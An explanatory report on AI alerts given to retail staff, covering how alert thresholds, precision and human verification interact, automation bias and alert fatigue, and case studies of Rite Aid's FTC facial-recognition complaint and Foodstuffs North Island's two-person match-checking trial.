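# AI alerts for shop staff: who decides, and what is known about automation bias and alert fatigue

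## What a store alert is and what the associate can do with it

A store alert is a message from software to a shop employee that something may need attention now, such as a face at the door that resembles one on a list, an item in a bag that the till has no record of, or a freezer that is getting warm. Shops have had simple alarms for decades, like the gate that beeps when someone carries a live security tag through. Today's systems use data from cameras, tills, temperature sensors and stock records, and send alerts to a handset, a headset or a screen behind the counter. Many retailers also use software that recommends decisions, such as an order quantity or a price, which a person can accept or change.

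Retailers often call shop employees associates, and here the word covers anyone in the shop who receives alerts, including managers and guards. An associate can act on an alert, dismiss it or escalate it. The usual reply to critics who ask what happens if the software is wrong is that a person checks. That check is more or less useful depending on how the alert came about and what the person is free to do with it.

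### From sensor to record

In a face-match system, for example, a camera at the entrance films each shopper. Software finds the face in the picture, converts it to a string of numbers, and compares those numbers with the ones stored for every image on the watchlist, the set of faces the retailer wants to know about. Each comparison produces a similarity score. If the highest score passes a threshold that the vendor or retailer set in advance, the system sends an alert, usually with the camera picture next to the watchlist picture. An associate looks at both pictures and at the shopper, then decides what to do. The system logs the alert and, if designed to, the associate's answer.

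Facewatch, a company that supplies facial recognition to British retailers, takes nine seconds on average to flag a person and sent shop staff more than half a million alerts in 2025, according to Tech Digest's *AI surveillance stopping 1,400 shoplifting crimes daily across UK retailers* (2026). Staff then watch the person or escort them out. Tech Digest describes the total as 1,415 interventions a day, but the figure is a count of alerts and doesn't show how many were correct or what staff did about them.

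The alert threshold sets the balance between false alarms (alerts when nothing has happened) and misses (real events with no alert). Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, analyse alerts with signal detection theory, in which a detector takes an ambiguous measurement and classifies it as "signal" or "noise". Signals score higher on average, but the two ranges overlap. For example, a stranger with a similar face, standing in good light, can score higher than a listed person who is looking at the floor. Because of this overlap, any threshold produces some errors of both kinds. Raising it gives fewer false alarms and more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Better cameras and software shrink the overlap, which changing the threshold cannot do.

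The handset buzzes the same way for a score just over the threshold as for one far above it, so the associate can't tell them apart unless the handset shows the score. The system logs dismissed alerts but not the incidents it missed, because those never triggered an alert. A false alarm may also look like a success if the shopper leaves quietly and nobody complains.

### The main kinds of alert

A face match is the most delicate kind, since it concerns a particular person who may have done nothing on this visit. An alert about an unscanned item at least concerns an event. In a new self-checkout system from Scandit, a data-capture company, a message first appears on the till's screen so that the shopper can correct the mistake, and an associate hears of it only if that fails, as Super Biz's *Do torby bez skanowania?* describes it. An honest slip can then end without anyone walking over. (Scandit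 also claims to recover or prevent more than 75% of self-checkout losses, which is a seller's figure.)

Related software monitors the whole shop for suspicious gestures. The French start-up Veesion has equipped 2,000 to 3,000 stores in France, according to The News International's *French supermarkets deploy AI to catch shoplifters as privacy debate looms*, and staff there receive a short video clip to review. The manager of a supermarket near Paris conceded that the gesture in an alert might be ambiguous. The clip at least lets him see what the software reacted to.

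Empty-shelf alerts are slower. Fortune (2019) described a system from the company Trax that used small battery-powered cameras on the shelf edge. Each camera sent eight images an hour, except any that showed a human face, to a server in the shop. The images then went to a data centre, which sent the results to associates. A store might need 500 or 600 of these cameras. Newer products use the cameras already in the shop. The Barcode Warehouse (2026), a British technology supplier, advertises real-time shelf alerts from its partner ShopperAI and claims they cut out-of-stock hours by "up to" 75%, which is again a seller's figure.

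A refrigeration alert typically goes out when a temperature sensor in the cabinet has read above a limit for a set number of minutes. The wait filters out the brief warming that follows an open door or a defrost cycle. Order and price recommendations differ from such alerts because there may be no event to detect. The software forecasts demand and proposes a number, which can be slightly or badly wrong. For example, an order of 40 loaves when 36 would have sold is a small error.

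| Kind | Time to answer | If the associate acts on an error | If a correct message goes unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face match | Seconds or minutes, while the person is in the shop | An innocent shopper faces suspicion, accusation or removal | A theft, sometimes a threat to staff |
| Unscanned item | Until the shopper leaves | An awkward check and a delay | The price of the item |
| Empty shelf | Hours | A wasted walk | Lost sales until someone notices |
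| Refrigeration fault | Minutes to a few hours | A wasted visit or engineer's call-out | Spoiled food, and illness if the shop sells it |
| Order or price recommendation | Until the order deadline or the price change | Surplus, waste or a wrong price | Empty shelves or lost margin |

### Act, dismiss, escalate

Acting on an alert means doing what it calls for. For a face match, that can range from keeping an eye on someone to the much more serious step of asking them to leave. Dismissing an alert means closing it as wrong or unimportant, and escalating it means passing it to someone with more authority or information.

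Escalation is easy to overlook, but it is the only one of the three answers that can change the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who correct single outputs as they appear from people who watch results over days or weeks and can recalibrate or redesign the software. An associate normally does only the former. She can dismiss an alert about a regular customer who resembles someone on the watchlist, but she cannot change the threshold or delete the image, so she will have to dismiss the same alert again unless she reports the problem to someone more senior who can get it fixed. If an alert is urgent, that person also has to respond before the shopper leaves.

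### What real authority takes

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have the power to make a relevant difference, know enough about the situation, control their own actions, and want to do the job properly. They warn against "pseudo-options", choices that only seem to influence the system. To meet these conditions on a shop floor, an associate needs information, time, competence, and permission to disagree without penalty.

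An associate needs information to judge an alert, such as two photographs, a date and the reason for the watchlist entry. With only the words "known thief", the associate can accept or reject the alert but has no grounds for either.

Time is harder to provide. Sterz and colleagues point out that someone with a few seconds to react may never learn enough to judge. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, has drawn up a self-assessment list for them, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It includes a maximum workload per shift and a rule that people doing oversight have no other tasks at the same time. Few shops could meet that rule, since the person holding the handset is often serving customers too.

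One objection to giving associates wide discretion is that they may be worse at the task than the software. Douer and Meyer measure a person's share in a decision as the part of their choices that the system's output does not predict. The share is zero if the alert alone determines their choices, and one if their choices are unrelated to the alert. They calculate that a poor judge with an accurate system should contribute about 12% if both are used to best effect, and a good judge with a poor system about 87%. A person who is much worse than the software at the task will make the results worse by overriding it freely, as some of their laboratory participants did. The objection is strong when an associate compares photographs of strangers. It is much weaker when she knows something the software does not, such as that the man in the picture is her neighbour or that the shelf is empty because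 the supplier has recalled the product.

Staff may be allowed to override an algorithm on paper but not in practice. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an algorithm that Poland's job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they were overworked and had no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The later checklist therefore asks for the task description to state the power to override explicitly. At the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, face-match alerts came with instructions, which narrowed the associate's choice before they had looked at the picture.

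Staff can be discouraged from disagreeing with an alert even without a formal penalty. The EDPS observes that an operator may avoid overriding an output for fear that it will later prove correct. Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to file a report after each override can also deter people who think they could not justify themselves. Targets can discourage careful review too. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments, many employees processed debt notices without proper review because management rewarded volume. Ranking shop staff by response time could have a similar effect. An associate can also defend acting on a false alarm more easily than dismissing a correct alert, because she can point to the handset in the first case but only to her own judgement in the second. The EDPS recommends a power to halt the whole system "without risk of reprisal".

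The list has not yet been tested in shops. Sterz and colleagues reach their conditions by argument, and the EDPS's cases come mostly from public offices, hospitals and transport. Some experimental evidence suggests that having no meaningful choice changes how people see their own role. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no such choice while overseeing a drone felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash that followed.

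### Systems that wait and systems that go ahead

Suppose software proposes an order of 60 trays of strawberries. The system could be designed to send the order to the supplier only when the manager confirms it, or to send it at six o'clock unless she changes it. If she is stuck at a till until seven, she gets no strawberries under the first design and 60 trays under the second. Douer and Meyer use the term supervisory control for arrangements in which a person sets goals, monitors, and steps in only if necessary.

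When the system goes ahead with an order unless the manager changes it, an unchanged order in the record may mean that she agreed with it or that she never saw it. A low override rate doesn't show which.

A system that waits for approval can still become automatic in practice if the person approves everything. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) treats a decision as effectively automated when the operator accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, likewise looks for a person to have real influence over a decision before it takes effect. A face-match alert formally waits for approval, since nothing happens to the shopper until an associate acts, but a self-checkout that freezes mid-transaction has already acted, and the associate can only undo the freeze.

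### Two opposite failures

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of checking and judging for oneself. It produces commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong alert, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because no alert came. A guard who escorts out a shopper although the two photographs plainly differ has made a commission error. An associate who no longer looks at the freezer thermometers, and so misses a warm cabinet with a broken sensor, has made an omission error. People can make either error without being lazy. Sterz and colleagues note that the bias is most likely with a system that usually works, because it is then rational to pay attention to something else.

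Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to alerts, including correct ones, caused by the alerts' number, repetition or low precision (the share of alerts that are correct). It has at least two sources. *Tale of Seven Alerts* (2021), a study of emergency messages to mobile phones, distinguishes the "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms destroy trust, from habituation, in which people stop taking in messages they have seen too often. Removing false alarms should help with distrust, but habituation can set in even if every message is true, so reducing it requires fewer repetitions.

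Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which is responding when an alert comes, from reliance, which is trusting that all is well when none comes. Douer and Meyer describe the two as somewhat independent, with different factors affecting each. Commission errors come from too much compliance, omission errors come from too much reliance, and alert fatigue shows up as too little compliance. An associate can have too little compliance and too much reliance at once, ignoring the handset when it buzzes but still assuming that nobody is stealing when it is silent.

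This is why a single remedy will not work. The obvious way to reduce commission errors is to slow people down, with a second look or a second person before anyone approaches the shopper, while the obvious way to reduce fatigue is to send fewer, better alerts that staff can answer quickly. In a shop where most alerts are false, adding a compulsory form to every alert gives tired staff another reason to ignore them. Raising the threshold until nearly every alert is correct means missing more events, and associates who have never seen a wrong alert have little reason to look hard when one is wrong. Extra alert sources might catch events that one sensor misses, but they would also interrupt staff more often.

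### How often an alert is right

Precision depends on the software and also on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among all the cases the system scans:

precision = true alerts / (true alerts + false alerts)

True alerts equal real events times the hit rate, and false alerts equal all other cases times the false alarm rate.

In this invented example, a shop has 4,000 entries a day, 4 of them by people on the watchlist. The system recognises 90% of listed people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. That gives 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 true alerts a day and 3,996 × 0.001 = 4.0 false ones. Precision is 3.6 / 7.6, or 47%. More than half of the alerts are wrong, even though the system is right about 99.9% of unlisted shoppers, because there are so many more unlisted shoppers than listed ones.

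If the retailer chooses a stricter threshold, with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 0.01%, the system produces 3.2 true alerts and 0.4 false ones a day, and precision rises to 89%. But it also misses 0.8 listed people a day, up from 0.4.

If only one listed person came in each day, the same software at the original threshold would produce 0.9 true alerts and still 4.0 false ones, for a precision of 18%. A manager therefore needs to know the base rate in her shop, as well as the vendor's accuracy figures, to judge how far to trust her alerts. The similarity score measures how alike two pictures are, so a score of 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance that the alert is right.

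### When to act

How sure should an associate be before acting? Let p be the probability that the alert is right. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false action. Holding back has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss, which in this setting means leaving a real event unanswered. Acting is the better choice when holding back would cost more, and rearranging gives the rule:

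act when p > cost of a false action / (cost of a false action + cost of a miss)

Doctors use the same reasoning. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. That threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) covers the corresponding problem for machine-learning classifiers whose errors carry different penalties.

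The precision an alert needs before it is worth acting on depends heavily on the kind of alert. If a false accusation is 20 times as bad as a missed theft, the alert needs a precision of 20 / 21, or about 95%. If a needless shelf check is a third as bad as a missed gap, the alert needs only 25%. (These ratios are invented too.) A shelf alert with 47% precision is therefore well worth checking. A face match with the same precision falls far short of justifying an accusation, and the 89% precision at the stricter threshold is still too low.

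So verification, a person's check that the alert is correct before anyone acts on it, has to make up the difference. At 47% there are 0.9 true alerts for every false one, and the 95% bar requires 20, so the check has to improve the odds about 22-fold. An associate who confirms 95% of the true matches would have to reject about 96% of the false ones, or only about 62% with the stricter threshold. These figures assume that her mistakes are independent of the software's. That is doubtful if she is comparing the same two pictures, because the strangers the software wrongly matches are the ones who look most like the person on the list.

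An associate also has options between accusing someone and closing the alert. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probability thresholds for a doctor. She should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat above the upper one, and order a test in between. An associate in the middle range can look again, escalate, or take a milder step, such as watching the shopper. If wrongly watching a shopper is half as bad as missing a theft, watching is justified when the probability of theft is above 33%, as it is for the 47% alert.

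The threshold depends on who weighs the harms. A theft shows up in the retailer's stock figures, but much of the harm from a false accusation falls on the shopper. A retailer that counts only its own losses will put the ratio far below 20, and the same formula will then give a much lower threshold.

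## Rite Aid: face-match alerts that came with instructions

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in some of its stores from October 2012 to July 2020 (Fortune, 2023). When the software matched a shopper to the watchlist, it sent an alert to associates' company phones, generally with instructions on what to do about the person. The fullest account is a complaint that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, filed in federal court in December 2023 (FTC, 2023). It covers associates who followed wrong alerts and alerts that nobody answered, often with figures from the company's own records.

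The complaint is one side's account, and no court has ruled on it. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and said in a statement that it "fundamentally disagree[d]" with those about facial recognition. It said it had run a pilot programme in a limited number of stores and ended it before the FTC began to investigate. The FTC alleges that a full deployment followed the pilot. Reuters counted 200 stores over about eight years in a 2020 investigation quoted in *Rite-Aid Outed For Using Facial Recognition Tech* (Haynes, 2020). That may be a limited number for a national chain, so the two sides may disagree less about the number of stores than they appear to, though eight years is a long time for a pilot.

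The FTC also chose its examples to win a case. It doesn't count the correct matches or the thefts the system prevented, so its evidence can show how the human check failed but not how often it worked.

### The alert on the phone

According to the FTC, Rite Aid trained store security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" in its watchlist, which grew to at least tens of thousands of people. The pictures came from security cameras and employees' phones, and in some cases staff photographed an image on a video monitor. Many were blurred or badly lit, and the company generally kept the pictures indefinitely.

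An alert usually contained two photographs, one from the watchlist and one just taken by the camera. It generally left out the similarity score, although the software had calculated one and Rite Aid had chosen the threshold with its vendors. Alerts from the second of the two vendors warned that the match was only "PROBABLE" and that "Discretion is advised".

Below the warning, so to speak, stood the instruction, which depended on why the person was on the list. The FTC names four types:

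- "Approach and Identify", which most watchlist entries carried. Associates were to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.
- "Observe and Provide Customer Service".
- "Pharmacy Patient – Escort to Pharmacy".
- "911 Alert", or "Potentially Violent – Notify Law Enforcement and Observe". For a "911 Alert", associates were to call the emergency number and report that a potentially violent or dangerous person had entered.

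### What the associate had to decide

Rite Aid told associates to follow the alert's instruction if they believed the match was correct. Associates only had to judge whether the two photographs showed the same person, because the company had already decided what should happen if they did.

There is a reasonable case for deciding the response in advance, because fixed instructions make stores more consistent and spare workers from improvising when a violent person walks in. The pharmacy instruction may also have let some listed people collect their medicine. But an instruction written in advance can only suit the person on the watchlist, so a wrong match leaves staff with instructions meant for someone else.

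It also ties the response to a yes-or-no answer. As the previous section's arithmetic showed, watching a shopper can be justified on much weaker evidence than throwing them out. But a Rite Aid associate who thought a match was about as likely to be right as wrong had no instruction for that case. She could either dismiss the match or treat it as true and do whatever the alert called for, up to calling the police. There was also no standard for how sure she should be before she "believed" a match.

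Rite Aid decided how associates should respond to alerts, so it also weighed the possible harms for them. The FTC describes an internal presentation, made after the pilot, that argued for expanding the system. The only risk it listed was "media attention and customer acceptance", not the harm to shoppers whom staff wrongly accused.

Associates had only to decide whether the faces matched, and they had little help with that. Company policy called for one to two hours of training, but Rite Aid almost never checked or recorded whether employees had completed it. The material mostly explained how to use the websites and apps and how to add people to the watchlist. It mentioned false alarms briefly or not at all. The FTC alleges that the company never taught employees how to compare two faces, how to tell whether a camera picture was good enough to compare, or how bias affects such comparisons.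 Some employees used the system without authorisation, and so without any of this training. The experiments covered later show that comparing strangers' faces is hard even in good conditions.

As a further check, "Approach and Identify" told the associate to call out the name on the watchlist before asking a person to leave. The test was crude, but an innocent shopper might well say that the name was not hers, which would be evidence from outside the two photographs. By July 2020, however, most entries had no name. Staff recorded thousands of cases in which they asked someone to leave based on an entry without a name, and Rite Aid did not require them to look at identification first.

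Secrecy also made mistakes harder to correct. The FTC alleges that Rite Aid told employees not to reveal the technology to shoppers. Employees who complied could not explain that a computer had matched the shopper's face to a photograph, so the shopper could not ask to see the photograph and point out that it showed someone else.

Rite Aid's system prompted security staff to check a match for accuracy before they acted, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Reuters investigation. The associate could reject a match, but she had no score, often no name, and no training in comparing faces, so she lacked most of what would have made the check useful. The system at Foodstuffs North Island, described in the next section, required two people to agree on each match.

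### Acting on wrong alerts, and going further than the alert asked

In one incident that Rite Aid investigated internally, the software matched a Black woman to a watchlist image that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". Staff called the police and asked the woman to leave before they realised the alert was wrong. Noticing the difference between the two women would not have required training in face comparison. The associates may not have looked properly at the photographs, or they may have looked and trusted the alert over what they saw. The FTC does not report which happened, but either would be a commission error of the kind that automation bias produces.

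In another case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. Her mother told the company that she had missed work because her daughter was so distraught. None of the four types of instruction the FTC lists calls for a search, so if the alert carried one of them, the staff went beyond it.

Employees' records suggest that they often took more aggressive action than the alert had instructed. Between December 2019 and July 2020, when an alert told them only to observe a shopper or provide customer service, they recorded asking the shopper to leave more often than they recorded observing the shopper.

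Associates accepted the alert's identification, which the software could get wrong, but departed from the response the company had chosen, so this doesn't look like simple obedience to a machine. Habit may be one reason. Most watchlist entries carried the instruction to approach the person and ask them to leave, and an associate who had done that many times might do it again without reading that an entry called for something else. Staff who had dealt with thefts may also have simply wanted the suspected person gone. The FTC alleges that Rite Aid knew associates frequently departed from its policies and did nothing to improve training or oversight, which would have left little to stop them.

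The comparison covers only the responses that staff recorded, which were a minority. Staff probably under-recorded observation, because an associate who asks a shopper to leave may want a record in case of a complaint, while one who only watches a shopper has little to report. Removals may therefore have been less dominant than they were in the log. Even so, the log is enough to show that staff did not reliably respond mildly to a mild instruction. A retailer that counts an "observe" instruction on less serious alerts as a safeguard would need to check what staff do next.

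### Alerts that nobody closed

The second vendor's technology let employees "resolve" an alert by entering what had happened, for example that it was a "Bad Match" or that they had asked the person to leave. Company policy required them to resolve every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they left about two thirds unresolved.

They had reason to be sceptical. In one five-day period the system sent over 900 alerts for a single watchlist image, in more than 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles and Seattle. Staff acted on several of these alerts, including by asking shoppers to leave. Employees in the Bronx added another image on 16 May 2020, and by July it had produced over 1,000 alerts, more than 99% of them from stores in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and the image stayed active even though every recorded outcome was "Bad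 Match".

This looks a lot like alert fatigue. According to the FTC, employees expressed frustration about false alarms from watchlist entries that distant stores had created, which is the kind of distrust one would expect from the "cry wolf" effect. The response to the Bronx image may be another sign. Staff resolved about a third of all alerts but fewer than 3% of those for that image, which kept producing wrong alerts.

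But an unresolved alert shows only that nobody filled in the outcome. At least four things could have happened:

- The associate never saw the alert, perhaps because she was serving a customer.
- She saw it and ignored it.
- She compared the photographs, correctly decided that they showed different people, and went back to work.
- She acted on it, perhaps wrongly, and didn't record what she had done.

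Only the first two involve a failure to respond, and the first may have nothing to do with fatigue. In the third, the human check works as intended, except that staff don't report the result. This could explain much of the Bronx record, if Los Angeles staff recognised the same wrong face at a glance and saw no point in reporting it again. They would have been right that reporting achieved little, since the image stayed on the list. The fourth means that the unresolved alerts may also include commission errors.

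Evidence of alert fatigue would ideally show associates responding less as alerts accumulated, to correct alerts as well as wrong ones. The FTC gives only one overall share for about eight months, with no trend and no breakdown by true and false matches. That period also includes the first months of the covid-19 pandemic, when pharmacy staff had many other demands on their time.

The number of alerts suggests that volume was not the main problem in a typical store. The FTC states that 1,000 alerts were nearly 5% of the total between mid-May and July 2020, so there were a little over 20,000 in all. Spread over about 200 stores, that is a rough average of 100 alerts per store, or one or two a day, though some stores must have had far more. Low precision, competing work and the lack of any consequence for leaving an alert open seem more likely explanations, but the published figures are not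 enough to distinguish between them.

### How missing records hid the error rate

Rite Aid's records could not show how precise its alerts were. The first system had no way to record the outcome of an alert, and staff using the second left about two thirds of the outcomes blank.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a system sends 900 alerts and staff resolve 300, marking 150 as bad matches and treating 150 as correct. If all 600 unresolved alerts were also correct, precision would be 750 / 900, or 83%. If all of them were wrong, it would be 150 / 900, or 17%. In general, if staff resolve a share r of alerts and a share q of those are correct, then

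r × q ≤ precision ≤ r × q + (1 − r)

The gap between the two limits is 1 − r, where r is the share of alerts resolved. With a third of alerts resolved, the range is two thirds wide whatever the staff reported. A manager could not have used that range to decide whether to tighten the threshold or trust the alerts more.

There is no good reason to assume that the unresolved alerts resemble the resolved ones, which would give a precision of 50% in the example. Overall precision was lower than that if staff skipped the paperwork for obviously wrong matches, and higher if they mainly reported mistakes that annoyed them. The 150 "correct" alerts are also uncertain, because the people who judged them had no training in face comparison. An entry recording that a shopper left when asked does not show that she was the person on the watchlist.

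According to the FTC, Rite Aid did not measure the false alarm rate during its pilot, did not ask either vendor for test results, and did no regular testing afterwards. The first vendor's contract expressly disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Reliably checking a random sample of 400 alerts would have been enough to estimate the share that were correct to within about five percentage points.

Someone with access to the whole alert log could have found some of the errors by comparing times and places, without comparing any faces. Between December 2019 and July 2020, the system sent over 5,000 alerts in stores more than 100 miles from the one that had listed the person. Over 2,000 alerts came so soon after an alert for the same image in a distant store that one person could not plausibly have caused both. One image from Los Angeles produced over 30 alerts in New York and Philadelphia, each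 within 24 hours of an alert in California. An associate in Philadelphia had no obvious way to know about the California alerts, because she saw the alerts for her own store.

Low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. The FTC found that alerts were significantly more likely to have low scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where White people were. So were alerts for watchlist entries with typically feminine names. About 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. The FTC alleges that Rite Aid did not change its policies in response. If the phone had displayed the score, an associate could at least have treated a weak match with more suspicion.

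The missing records also meant that one associate's judgement rarely helped the next. Staff in various cities reported over 100 bad matches to an image from Norfolk, Virginia. In multiple other cases, employees watched shoppers more closely or barred them from the store because of likely false matches to the same image. Dismissing an alert protected one shopper, but the image kept producing alerts in stores where other associates might believe them.

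### What the order required, and what became of the chain

A federal judge signed the settlement on 23 February 2024. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores or on its websites for five years. It also required the company to delete the photographs and videos from the old system, and any data, models or algorithms derived from them. Before using any other biometric surveillance, or facial recognition after the ban, Rite Aid had to set up a monitoring programme. Several of the programme's rules address failures described in the complaint.

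Rite Aid had to test the system before deployment and at least once a year, in conditions close to those of actual use, including the role of the people operating it. The operators' role matters because a vendor's laboratory results are weak evidence of how the system will perform in a store where a hurried associate makes the final decision. The company had to measure how often outputs were wrong and whether the error rate differed by characteristics such as race, sex or age. It also had to assess how far other evidence, such as official identity documents, could confirm a match.

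The order required operators to be trained at least once a year. The training had to cover how to judge whether an output is wrong, how to assess image quality, and the system's known limitations. It also had to cover human biases, and the order named automation bias and confirmation bias (the tendency to see what one already expects) as examples.

Rite Aid had to document every output found to be wrong and every action staff took because of an output. At least once a year it had to review those actions, and it had to remove operators who increased the risk to shoppers. It also had to review the watchlist at least monthly and remove any image that had produced two or more wrong outputs. Under that rule, the Bronx image should have been removed at the first review, since staff had marked it as a bad match far more than twice. The rule only works if someone records the errors, and the later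 section on remedies considers whether better recording improves alerts in practice.

Rite Aid also had to notify people when it put them on a watchlist or took potentially harmful action because of the system's output, unless safety or the nature of the incident prevented notice. It had to investigate their complaints and report back within a set time. An innocent shopper could then correct an error that the associate had not.

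Rite Aid could not deploy a system without sound scientific evidence that its outputs were likely to be accurate, and it had to stop using one if it could not promptly remove a substantial risk of harm. But the programme did not require alerts to show a score or forbid attaching an instruction to a match. A better-trained associate, working with a better watchlist, could in principle have received much the same message as before.

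The order bound only Rite Aid, although the FTC told other companies using such technology to "take note". It had little time to change anything at Rite Aid. The chain entered bankruptcy in October 2023 and came out in September 2024 (Valinsky, 2025, *The brands we lost in 2025*). It filed again in 2025, with 1,277 stores left according to Fast Company's *Rite Aid store closures update*, and sold most of its prescription business to competitors. The last 89 stores have since closed, and IBTimes UK's *Walgreens Store Closures 2026* (2026) notes that no one offered to buy the whole chain. Rite Aid ceased trading in October 2025, more than three years before the ban would have ended and the company could have tried facial recognition under the new rules.

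## Foodstuffs North Island: two people check every match

Foodstuffs North Island, the franchisor of more than 300 New Zealand supermarkets, trialled facial recognition in 25 of them from 8 February to 7 September 2024. The stores kept using it after the trial, and Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) sets out how they intend to continue. Under its rules, two trained people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

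The company had used facial recognition since at least 2018, and in 29 stores by November 2022, according to Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial*. But it had apparently not recorded whether the system made anyone safer. The Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, recommended a trial, ran an inquiry alongside it, and found in June 2025 that the trial complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act. The trial and inquiry produced public figures for correct matches as well as mistakes, which the complaint against Rite Aid did not provide.

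### From watchlist to record

Each store has its own watchlist, which it does not share with other stores. Staff can list people who have assaulted, threatened or abused someone, damaged property, stolen or tried to steal high-value items, or returned while banned for such behaviour. They can also list accomplices, such as a getaway driver. They may not list anyone under 18 or anyone with a disability. Two authorised people have to confirm that a person meets the criteria and that the picture is good enough. Offenders stay on the list for up to two years and accomplices for three months.

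When someone walks in, the procedure runs as follows:

1. A camera captures the person's face, and the software compares it with the store's watchlist. If no comparison scores 93% or more, the system deletes the image within 60 seconds.
2. If one does, authorised staff receive an alert.
3. Two of them check the match. Their training covers how to do this, for example by looking carefully at the CCTV footage.
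4. Unless both find the faces "reasonably identical", nobody takes any action.
5. If both do, staff respond. Contracted security guards may help, but only after the two have confirmed the match.
6. One person updates the alert and adds a description of what happened to the watchlist entry, and another verifies the description.
7. At midnight the system deletes the new image. It first emails the other details of the alert to the company, which keeps them for three years.

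If the two people disagree, staff leave the shopper alone. The watchlist entry describes what the listed person did last time, so staff can judge how to respond. Rite Aid's alerts, by contrast, came with an instruction. Staff review every entry each quarter and can remove those that produced too many false alarms.

The deletion at midnight protects shoppers' privacy but makes the check harder to audit. A month later, a reviewer can see that two people confirmed a match but cannot compare the faces again unless the separate CCTV system still has the footage.

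This is the company's own account of what should happen. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* (FRT is facial recognition technology) called for the documented processes and settings to be updated to match what happened in practice, so the two evidently differed during the trial. The Commissioner's staff visited ten of the stores, but Foodstuffs supervised their interviews with employees, according to Sagen's *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties that draws on the full inquiry report.

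### What a second person can add

Suppose, using invented figures, that one person checking alone would accept 10% of false matches and 95% of true ones. If two such people judge independently and both must accept a match, they accept only 1% of false matches, but also fewer true ones, about 90%. If the second person always goes along with the first, the pair accepts 10% of false matches and 95% of true ones, the same as one person alone.

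Real pairs probably fall somewhere in between. Both people look at the same pictures, so a close lookalike may fool them both. A junior associate may also hesitate to contradict a manager who has already said yes. Two people must confirm each match, but the procedure doesn't require them to decide separately or to keep their first answers from each other. A later section covers experiments on whether a second checker helps.

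The rule also requires two authorised people to be free while the shopper is still in the store. If only one is on shift, the procedure is to do nothing, which is safe for an innocent shopper but leaves staff with an alert they can't use. Staff may then be tempted to skip the second check, particularly if the person on the list has been violent.

### About two alerts a week

During the trial the cameras made 225,972,004 face scans, including repeat scans of the same people, and the system sent 1,742 alerts, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner. That is roughly one alert for every 130,000 scans. Staff confirmed 1,208 of the alerts, or 69%.

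This is the best available estimate of the system's precision, but it depends on the judgement of the people who checked the matches. They may have confirmed some wrong matches and failed to confirm some right ones, for instance because of a poor picture. In Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024), the company's general counsel, Julian Benefield, claimed that "we've gotten it right over 98% of the time". That figure can't describe the software's alerts, because staff did not confirm 31% of them. It is closer to a success rate for the whole process, after people had filtered the alerts.

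Confirming a match did not commit staff to confronting the person. Scarlatti, the analytics firm that evaluated the trial, found that staff approached the person after around 50% of alerts, or about 870 times. Even if every approach followed a confirmed match, staff did not approach the person in more than 300 confirmed matches. RNZ (2024) reported that stores monitored some previous offenders and told others to leave.

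The average store received about 70 alerts over the whole trial. Foodstuffs calls it a six-month trial, but the official dates span just over 30 weeks, which gives 2.3 alerts per store per week:

1,742 / (25 × 30.4) ≈ 2.3

About 0.7 of these went unconfirmed, or one every ten days. Rite Aid's rough average was one or two alerts a day.

Fatigue from the number of alerts is therefore unlikely to explain the errors in this trial. Some stores must have had more alerts than others, but even one with ten times the average would have had only about three a day. Staff also had little reason to stop believing the alerts, since most were correct.

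Rare alerts may also cause problems. When several trained people share the work, one of them might go a week or more between alerts and get little practice at rejecting a wrong one. About seven in ten matches were confirmed, so staff would reasonably expect the next one to be right. This is closer to the conditions for automation bias than for alert fatigue, though nobody has published a test of either in these stores.

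### Nine people approached in error

Scarlatti counted nine cases in which staff approached the wrong person, including two in which they asked the shopper to leave. The evaluator attributed all nine to a failure in the human process, and RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) also attributed them to human error. Foodstuffs said it had apologised as soon as possible, given staff further training and changed how they verify matches.

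"Human error" describes only part of what went wrong, because the software had to flag the wrong person before staff could fail to reject her. The label makes sense if the company expects the software to make some mistakes and relies on staff to catch them. But it can also make training look like the only remedy, when better watchlist pictures or a higher threshold would stop some wrong matches from reaching staff.

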